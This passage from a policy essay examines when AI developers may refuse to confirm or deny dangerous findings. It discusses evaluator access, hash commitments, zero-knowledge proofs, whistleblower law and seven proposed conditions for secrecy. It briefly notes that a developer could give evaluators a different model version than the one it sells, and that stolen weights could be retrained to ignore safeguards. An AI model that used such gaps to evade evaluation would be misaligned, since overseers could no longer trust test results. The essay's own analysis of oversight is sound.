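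METR depends on the companies more for access than for money. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment for its assessments but does accept free use of the models. METR disagreed publicly with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, which is some evidence of independence, but both agreed that the danger was low. Nobody has seen what would happen if METR wanted to publish something that threatened a major release. Gyges is right that Anthropic could end the arrangement, and METR's only remedy would be to tell the public. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 will be in a stronger position because the law will require large developers to give them access.

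Sharing secrets with evaluators also gives attackers more places to steal them from. METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 attackers stole a key it used to run public models, and that in May others probed its systems and failed to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR tells only the researchers directly involved which developer's unreleased model they are studying, and they use a codename.

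In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as possible and not just a verdict. She accepts that outside scientists must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should not have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence also lets people judge the evaluators. Her argument concerns the risk of losing control of AI, where most of the evidence would be of little use to an attacker. It applies less well to a working attack on a cipher, because that evidence is itself dangerous. An evaluator can still publish how many experts checked the attack, how long they spent and how confident they were.

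### What an evaluator needs to see

Evaluators may miss dangerous capabilities if their tests are too limited. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators can only send the model requests and read its answers. With grey-box access, they can also see some of its internal workings, and with white-box access, they can see all of them and retrain the model. Deeper access helps evaluators find abilities that a model doesn't show in ordinary use. They also need time, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

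Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model can break into a water utility. If it can, a thorough evaluation would discover this 90% of the time and a hurried one 30%. The chance that the model has the ability falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.9), or about 1%, when the thorough evaluation finds nothing, but only to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.9), or about 7%, when the hurried one does. The public should therefore ask what access an evaluator had before being reassured by its report.

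Evaluators also have information to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer that sees the test questions could train its model on them, and that questions about weapons or hacking can themselves be dangerous. They define a privacy problem as an overlap between what one side needs to know and what the other wants to hide. The problem is mutual if this overlap exists in both directions, as when the evaluator needs to examine the model's internals and the developer needs to know what the evaluator is running on its computers.

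Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a developer could give evaluators one version of a model and sell another. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about how the model works but would let people check that two tests used the same version. The identifier is only useful if it matches the actual model, so someone outside the company would have to verify that it does.

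### Government testers

Governments can check some findings that a nonprofit can't. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5's cyber, biological and chemical abilities in 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute tested the same abilities and tried to get past the model's safeguards. Officials may know from secret sources which steps real weapons programmes failed at, and the NSA may know whether a weakness in a cipher is new. Officials can also compare confidential reports from two developers and tell whether both found the same flaw.

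But a government tester may have a conflict of interest, since an intelligence agency may want a weakness left unfixed so that it can exploit it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation does no spying, but it relies on intelligence agencies for some of its expertise. A judge who reads secret affidavits in private does not have this conflict, because a judge has no use for the ciphers they describe.

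Two episodes show how hard it is to judge such an agency from outside. In the 1970s the NSA advised IBM on a cipher called DES, and outsiders suspected that some unexplained tables in the design hid a weakness. In 1990 academics published a powerful new way to attack ciphers, and the tables turned out to resist it well. IBM's designers had already known of the attack but had kept quiet about it after talking to the NSA. In 2006 NIST, the US standards agency, approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted. Cryptographers soon showed that whoever chose its constants could have built in a back door, and NIST dropped it after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013. The NSA kept its reasons secret in both cases, and outsiders took years to learn that its advice had strengthened the DES tables and probably sabotaged Dual_EC_DRBG.

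Officials are therefore better able to show that a finding is real than that the public should not hear about it. To test the case for secrecy, the government could adopt Soghoian's proposal to brief independent cryptographers and leave them free to speak.

### Fixing a text in advance

A *cryptographic commitment* is a published code that fixes a hidden text, so that its author can later prove what they knew and when. Developers usually make the code with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same code. A developer can publish the code today and the text next year, and anyone can then run the function to check that the text matches the code. Robert Hooke did something similar in 1676, when he published his law of springs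 as an anagram and waited two years to explain it.

A hash can't be run backwards, but people can guess the text and check each guess. In November 2026, Charles Hoskinson, one of the people Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the title of Anthropic's lattice paper so that he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono then used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to recover the title, "basically just by guessing every plausible thing it could be", as Aaronson put it. The title was 16 words long, but most were standard terms in the field.

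Suppose a guesser divides such a title into ten phrases and thinks of 20 possibilities for each. That gives 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, titles, which a computer checking 10 billion a second would get through in about 17 minutes. A commitment about whether a finding exists would be far weaker, because the guesser would have only two statements to check: "our model broke this cipher" and "our model did not break this cipher."

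Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string to the title before hashing it, and keeping the string secret until he revealed the title. A string of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so even someone who had guessed the exact title would need up to 10²¹ years to confirm it at the same speed.

Anthropic and OpenAI could have used this method to let outsiders later verify the dates they are withholding. On the day each company reported a weakness to the government, it could have published a hash of the report combined with a random string. Once the danger had passed, it could reveal the report and the string, and outsiders could see how long it had waited to warn the public. But a hash published only when a company finds something could hint at the finding. To avoid this, the company would have to publish a hash every week, using a text such as "nothing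 to report" and a fresh random string when it had found nothing.

A commitment proves only that someone had a text by a certain date. The text could be false or leave out the worst finding. A dishonest company could also commit to several contradictory texts and later reveal the one that suited it, so companies should publish exactly one hash for each period. A hash also doesn't force anyone to reveal the text, but a company could give a copy of the text and the random string to an outside lawyer, with instructions to publish them on a fixed date.

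### Proving a result without revealing it

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing why. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend thinks they are identical. Your friend shows you the balls, hides them behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether they have changed places. If you couldn't see a difference, you would guess right half the time, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red. Cryptographers have developed versions of this exchange for any mathematical claim a computer can check.

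In March 2026, Google claimed to have an algorithm that could break a common form of elliptic curve cryptography using 1,175 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer, as Bischoff recounts in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*. Experts had thought such an attack needed at least 20 times as many, and the largest machines had just under 100. Google withheld the algorithm because it feared that others would misuse or improve it, and instead published a zero-knowledge proof that it had the algorithm.

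Bischoff considers the attempt a failure for two reasons. First, a team led by Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits found that the proof software would also accept false claims. The software could "prove", for example, that the attack needed none of the logical operations that any such algorithm must perform. Google fixed the flaw in mid-April. Second, the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days.

The flaw did not show that Google's claim was false, but until Google fixed it, outsiders again had to rely on the company's word. They had less reason to doubt Google than to doubt an unknown firm, which shows how much Google's reputation, rather than the proof, had persuaded them. The secret's short life is also a more general warning that even a perfect proof has to reveal what it proves. Here, every capable rival learned from the statement that a much better algorithm existed and how many qubits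 it needed.

A zero-knowledge proof hides a finding's content but confirms its existence, so a developer that wants to neither confirm nor deny a finding can't publish such a proof. It could still show one privately to a regulator that it didn't trust with the method. The technique best suits findings that a computer can check, such as whether an algorithm breaks a cipher within a certain number of steps. It can't establish whether a model could take over a real water utility, because that depends on facts about pumps and staff that no mathematical proof covers. Researchers hope to use such proofs to show that a particular model produced a particular test result, but Charnock and colleagues note that the tools must become more efficient before they can handle computations that large.

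### Employees who report

All these checks except a government's legal powers need the developer's cooperation, but employees can act without it. California's SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken that law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send each person who uses it monthly updates on how they are handling the report.

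This protection does not cover telling a reporter. It also does not mention contractors, and it probably would not cover an embedded assessor employed by METR. Other California law protects employees more broadly, but mainly when they report something they reasonably believe is illegal.

Securities law offers another route, because anyone can report a possible violation to the SEC. In large cases, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects, and a company may not use a confidentiality agreement to stop them from reporting. In the EU, people can report breaches of the AI Act to the AI Office. EU law also protects people who disclose a breach publicly if officials fail to act in time or the breach creates an imminent danger to the public interest.

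Most of these channels are for reporting violations of the law. A developer that refuses to say whether its unreleased model can break into water utilities may be acting lawfully, so an engineer who thinks the public should know may have no violation to report. If officials have classified the result, the engineer could go to prison for telling a newspaper. Companies have also used contracts to discourage criticism. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had used exit agreements to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to disparage the company. OpenAI then released former employees from those promises.

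An employee may also be wrong or have incomplete information. An engineer who sees an alarming test result may not know that the company has already warned every affected utility. In such cases, a confidential report is better than a leak if it goes to an official who can ask the company for the rest of the evidence and has the expertise to understand the answer.

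## When is a refusal to confirm or deny justified?

A developer could often lawfully refuse to say whether its unreleased model can break into water utilities, but it may still wrong the people it leaves uninformed. How badly it wrongs them depends partly on whether the refusal deceives them.

### Does a refusal deceive?

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. "We neither confirm nor deny" makes no claim about the finding, so it can't be a lie about it.

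People can also deceive by telling the truth, which philosophers call paltering. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that he has been ill for the past two weeks. That is true, but she had a date with him the night before. A spokesperson who says "none of the models we offer can do this" misleads the reporter in the same way.

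A flat refusal does not in itself give anyone a false belief. In *Secrets vs. Lies*, James Edwin Mahon argues that leaving a person ignorant is not deception, as some philosophers hold, because a person can lack the truth without believing anything false. But he quotes the philosopher Thomas Carson's view that withholding information can be deceptive when someone has promised to provide it or has a professional duty to do so. If a developer has promised to announce every capability threshold its models cross, and says nothing when a model crosses one, readers will conclude that none has been crossed. Openly refusing to answer would still break the promise, but it would at least warn readers to stop relying on the promise.

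A refusal is also deceptive if the developer intends it to create a false belief. For example, a chief executive whose company has found nothing might smile knowingly and refuse to discuss codebreaking, hoping investors will think the model can do it. By contrast, a company that refuses under a published rule that also applies when it has found nothing may leave some people wrongly suspecting a finding, but it has told them not to draw that conclusion.

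The philosopher Don Fallis, whom Mahon also discusses, thinks leaving people ignorant may be as bad as deceiving them, since either can be used to manipulate what they do. A utility manager who skips an inspection faces the same danger whether the developer lied or said nothing. But a manager who hears a refusal knows the question is open and can order the inspection anyway, whereas a false denial gives the manager no reason to order one. A refusal is therefore usually less wrong than a lie, though it can still do enough harm to need a justification.

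### Who has to justify the secret?

In her book *Secrets* (1983), the philosopher Sissela Bok held that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does. People need some control over what others know about them. In a passage Lee quotes in *Bok*, she connects that control with protecting a person's identity, plans, actions and property. A company also has plans and property to protect, which is a fair reason to keep its training methods secret.

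Bok was much more suspicious of secrecy combined with power, and argued that those with power over others should have to justify their secrets. The review *To Tell Or Not to Tell* describes her call for constant public discussion of which kinds of information a state may keep secret.

A developer might object that it isn't a state. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) bases one version of the right to know on citizenship, because officials act for citizens and so owe them an account. An AI company acts for its shareholders, and its customers can go elsewhere. However, the people who drink the utility's water never chose to be exposed to the model and can't opt out. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (Bruno, 2017) argues that democratic ideals impose duties of openness on private as well as public actors, while permitting some concealment.

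Being private also weakens the company's own claim to secrecy. The same article bases a government's right to keep secrets on the authority its citizens have given it. A developer has no such authority, so it has to justify its silence by the harm that silence prevents.

Mahon goes further than Bok and argues that even an ordinary secret needs some justification if it is relevant to the conversation. Someone who withholds information that they would want in the other person's place treats that person as less than an equal. Developers can apply this test to their own secrets. If a rival discovered a way around the system that guards a developer's model weights, the developer would want to know about the danger, even if the rival kept the method to itself. The developer would probably accept the rival's refusal to tell the newspapers if the rival had warned it privately.

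### Making the policy public

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson accepts that democracies need some secrets but wants the policy of keeping them to be public. He calls this "second order publicity about first order secrecy". For example, a police force can announce that it uses unmarked cars without saying which ones, and voters can then debate the practice.

Thompson and Amy Gutmann also distinguished shallow secrets, which people know exist, from deep ones, which they don't. David Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) gives the example of photographs of prisoners being abused. The photographs are a shallow secret if the public knows an agency is withholding them, and a deep one if nobody outside suspects they exist. A refusal to confirm or deny falls between the two, because the reporter knows what the developer might be hiding but not whether it is hiding anything.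 If nobody outside has thought to ask about a subject, a finding on it remains a deep secret as long as the developer stays silent.

Pozen argues that deep secrets are much harder to defend than shallow ones. Outsiders can't offer ideas or objections about something they have never heard of, and the few people who know may reinforce one another's mistakes. Deep secrets may also be more likely to leak. Thomas Tamm, a US Justice Department lawyer, called the *New York Times* about a secret surveillance programme, apparently because he had few ways to object to it inside the government.

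Thompson conceded that some policies work only if the public doesn't know about them. Pozen's example is a new virus that disease-control officials keep quiet about for a while because they don't yet know how dangerous it is and fear a panic. Pozen objects that the officials have decided for everyone else that avoiding panic matters more than letting people take precautions, even if the virus turns out to be harmless and their silence seems to have been right.

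An AI developer can usually avoid this problem by announcing a rule for a whole topic, such as unfixed weaknesses in widely used encryption, before it has anything to hide. But the rule has to be specific. Pozen points out that hardly any secret is deep if described generally enough, and a company that announces only that it "keeps some safety information confidential" gives the public nothing to debate.

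### Can anyone be trusted to judge?

Publishing the policy doesn't show whether a developer is following it. Sagar (2013), in *Secrets and Leaks*, doubts that lawmakers or judges can check a government's secrets, because they lack the information to assess the harm that disclosure would do. He argues that giving everything to a small group of lawmakers doesn't solve the problem, because "their own conduct as overseers" would also be hidden from the public (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books). The same objection applies to assessors embedded at an AI company.

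Sagar concludes that the public has to rely partly on leaks. He thinks an official may break the law to disclose a secret if the disclosure reveals an abuse of public authority, rests on clear and convincing evidence, does not threaten public safety disproportionately, is as limited as possible, and is made openly. He would allow anonymous leaks only to expose gross wrongdoing. Applied to a developer, these conditions might permit an engineer to reveal that a model can break into water utilities if the company has warned nobody, but not to publish the commands for doing so.

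Aftergood (2014), in a review of Sagar's *Secrets and Leaks*, replied that Sagar gives up on overseers too soon. Between 1996 and 2012, the panel of US officials that hears declassification appeals overturned the agency's decision fully in 27% of cases and partly in another 41%. Appeals are a poor guide to how much secrecy is excessive, but these figures show that insiders often rule against secrecy when their job is to review it.

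*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* describes ways to make overseers more trustworthy. In Germany, the majority and opposition parties take turns chairing the committee that oversees the intelligence services. The legal scholar Heidi Kitrosser has proposed telling a small group first and letting it pass the information to a larger one. Developers could combine these ideas by giving a finding to a reviewer who gains nothing from secrecy and may take a disagreement to a second body. Sagar's doubts are a strong reason not to rely on a single overseer, but they apply less to two overseers with different interests.

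### What a developer gains from silence

Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, wrote in *Secrecy & Whistleblowing* that needless government secrets usually served the administration's domestic political interests. A company may be tempted to keep secrets for similarly self-interested reasons. If a model it is testing has broken into someone else's computers, refusing to discuss the incident may protect the company from a lawsuit and a fall in its share price. The company can still say it is refusing in order to protect the public.

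A company can also profit by making a finding sound more dangerous than it is. "We can't talk about what our new model did to encryption" suggests a very powerful product, and nobody can check the claim. A developer that hints at a finding to investors has already lost whatever protection a refusal offered, so it should confirm the finding to everyone else.

A company can profit from a secret that it has good reason to keep, so a conflict of interest doesn't prove that a refusal is wrong. But the conflict is a reason to take the decision away from people whose pay depends on sales or the share price, and to require whoever decides to write down their reason the same day. A reviewer can then compare that reason with the one the company gives later.

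### Seven conditions

These arguments support the following standard. A developer may refuse to say whether a finding exists only if:

1. knowing that it exists would help somebody do serious harm;
2. a vaguer or redacted admission would do much the same harm;
3. a body with the power and skill to act on the finding knows all of it;
4. the developer says nothing false or half-true about it;
5. the developer announced its rule beforehand and applies it to good and bad news alike;
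6. people who could protect themselves have had a warning they can use;
7. the refusal ends on a set date unless an outside reviewer extends it.

A refusal to confirm or deny is justified only if the harm it prevents would come from someone using the answer to carry out an attack. If public alarm or a falling share price counted, the worst findings would always qualify for secrecy. Alarm can do damage, for example if customers rush to withdraw their money from a bank, but a company can usually limit it by publishing advice alongside the news. The developer should also have to say who would benefit from a confirmation and how. The legal scholar David Paciocco argues that even on national security, governments should have to show that suppression is truly necessary. A company that can profit from its own secrecy should meet at least that standard.

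A developer can often safely disclose a finding in general terms even when the details would be dangerous. If it can safely say that its model has found a weakness in some widely used cipher, the danger of naming the cipher doesn't justify refusing to say that much. If reporters then ask about each cipher in turn, the developer can refuse to confirm or deny any of them.

Telling a body that can act on the finding brings in people whose duties differ from the developer's. Pozen similarly argues that telling a few Justice Department lawyers about a CIA plot could change the outcome, because their main job is to enforce the law. Likewise, telling one regulator may do more good than telling fifty more of the company's own engineers. If the developer tells an intelligence agency that might exploit the weakness, it should also tell a body whose job is defence.

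The ban on false statements and half-truths seems perverse if a lie would prevent a catastrophe and a refusal wouldn't. Perhaps a developer in that position should lie, but lying requires a much stronger justification than refusing to confirm or deny. If the public later discovered the lie, people would also be less likely to believe the company's next truthful denial.

A rule of refusing to confirm or deny findings has to cover tests that find no dangerous capability. If the developer refused only after finding one, the refusal would reveal the finding. Announcing the rule before the developer has a secret to protect also gives critics a chance to object before then.

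Warning people is the hardest condition to meet, because every warning also hints at what the developer found. If private warnings can't reach everyone and people won't take a precaution without knowing the reason for it, the developer should stop refusing to confirm or deny the finding whenever disclosing the reason would help defenders more than attackers.

An end date stops a temporary secret from becoming permanent. Later disclosure lets the public discover wrongdoing, but often too late to put it right, so someone also has to review the secret while the developer is still keeping it. If the reviewer extended a refusal only where the developer had found a dangerous capability, the extension would reveal the finding. The reviewer therefore has to extend it for a whole topic, including the tests that found nothing dangerous.

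### Six cases

Suppose in each case below the developer has informed a suitable body, said nothing misleading and announced its rule in advance. It must still make any report the law requires. The table shows whether the developer may refuse to tell the public that the finding exists, and what it may keep secret after confirming the finding.

| Finding | May it refuse? | What it may withhold after admitting the finding |
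|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a biological threshold | No | Test questions and the steps the model helped with |
| A cryptographic weakness has no fix | Yes, with a review every six months | The method |
| A software flaw awaits a patch | Sometimes, until the disclosure deadline | The flaw's location, until users have had time to patch |
| A test model enters a third party's systems | No | The victim's name, if the victim wishes, and any unfixed flaws |
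| Somebody steals model weights | Briefly, during the investigation | How investigators are tracing the thief |
| An intruder exposes customer data | No | Details of any security hole that is still open |

Confirming that a model has crossed a biological threshold doesn't give a would-be attacker a method. It may attract thieves and people who want to misuse the model, so the developer could reasonably take a few days to tighten its security before confirming. After that, companies that make custom DNA, health officials and the public all have reason to know. A longer refusal could be justified for a narrower question, such as whether the model found a way to make one particular virus spread more easily, because a trained virologist could learn from a yes that a difficult project was worth attempting.

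The case for refusing is strongest when a model finds a cryptographic weakness that can't be fixed. For example, a model might find a practical attack on a cipher built into the chips of ten million electricity meters, which nobody can update remotely. Experts had thought the cipher was sound, so confirming the finding would encourage attackers to look for the weakness. Few ciphers are used in this way, so even a vague admission would narrow their search. The developer can privately warn the few dozen companies that run the meters, and householders can do nothing useful with the news.

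But the developer may be wrong that there is no fix. An outside engineer might know how to filter the meters' traffic, for instance, but could not suggest it without hearing of the problem. The six-monthly review should therefore include independent cryptographers. By contrast, the warning about the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 had to be public, because replacements were available and very many organisations had to install them.

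Whether an AI developer may refuse to confirm or deny a software flaw depends largely on how much confirmation would narrow an attacker's search. Confirming that a web browser contains a flaw reveals almost nothing. But if the developer confirms a flaw in a 2,000-line program that runs a medical pump, someone with a good AI model might find it in an afternoon. The developer could then refuse to say whether it had found anything in that program until the vendor's deadline, but if hospitals can disconnect the pump, it should tell them immediately.

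When a test model breaks into someone else's systems, the victim needs to know at once, and confirming the break-in gives other attackers little useful information. Refusing to confirm it would mainly protect the developer from blame. If the victim wants privacy, the developer can confirm the break-in without naming them.

The case for refusing is less obvious when a model's weights have been stolen, because the thief already knows about the theft. But the thief may not know that the company has noticed, and either a confirmation or a denial would reveal whether it has. If somebody is offering the files for sale, a confirmation would also tell buyers that they are genuine. These reasons justify refusing for perhaps two weeks while investigators work, provided the company responds to every rumour of a theft in the same way. They no longer justify it once the thief has copied the model widely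 or knows about the investigation. By then, banks and other likely targets need to prepare for a model that anyone with the files can retrain to ignore its safeguards.

Customers need to know that an intruder has exposed their data so that they can change their passwords and watch their bank accounts. The intruder learns little from the announcement except that someone noticed, and the company can prepare for that by fixing the vulnerability first. The fix should take hours or days, and the only reason to refuse to confirm the breach for longer than that is to avoid embarrassment.

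### Where people would still disagree

People outside the United States may reasonably doubt that telling a US agency is enough. Telling only officials in Washington about a weakness does not protect a hospital in Brazil, which may be one of the agency's targets. Telling more governments could help, but each one might leak the finding or use it.

It is also unclear what a developer should do about a danger that it didn't foresee and so has no announced rule for. Allowing refusals only under a rule announced in advance could expose the public to an attack because the company planned poorly, but waiving that requirement would reward companies that don't plan. A reasonable compromise is to allow a refusal of a few weeks if an outside reviewer approves it and the company later admits that it had no rule.

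A stricter standard would forbid refusals altogether. Developers could keep the details secret but would have to confirm every serious finding within, say, 30 days. The best argument for this is that developers would judge for themselves whether they met the seven conditions, and would tend to decide in their own favour. Pozen notes that secret programmes tend to grow beyond their original purpose. A flat rule is also easier to enforce, because once a finding comes to light, a regulator only has to check whether the developer confirmed it on time.

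Whether a ban on refusals is the better rule depends on how many refusals are justified and how much harm they prevent or cause. Suppose developers refuse to confirm 100 real findings, and only five of those refusals are justified. A ban would do harm in five cases and good in 95. It would be the better rule unless each justified refusal prevented, on average, more than 19 times as much harm as each unjustified one caused.

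Supporters of a looser standard could reply that a factor of 19 is quite possible, since one early hint about a weakness in the world's payment systems might do more damage than dozens of embarrassing secrets. They could add that a developer can't know on the first day which harmless-looking fact will help an attacker, but can always speak later. On this view, if the developer tells the government within a day, a plausible account of the harm should be enough to justify a refusal, as it is for the CIA.

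This argument is persuasive for the first few weeks, when the developer is still assessing what it has found and few defenders could act on a warning. It weakens with every month that defenders go unwarned. A looser standard is therefore much easier to justify with a fixed limit, perhaps 90 days, after which the developer would have to meet all seven conditions or confirm the finding.
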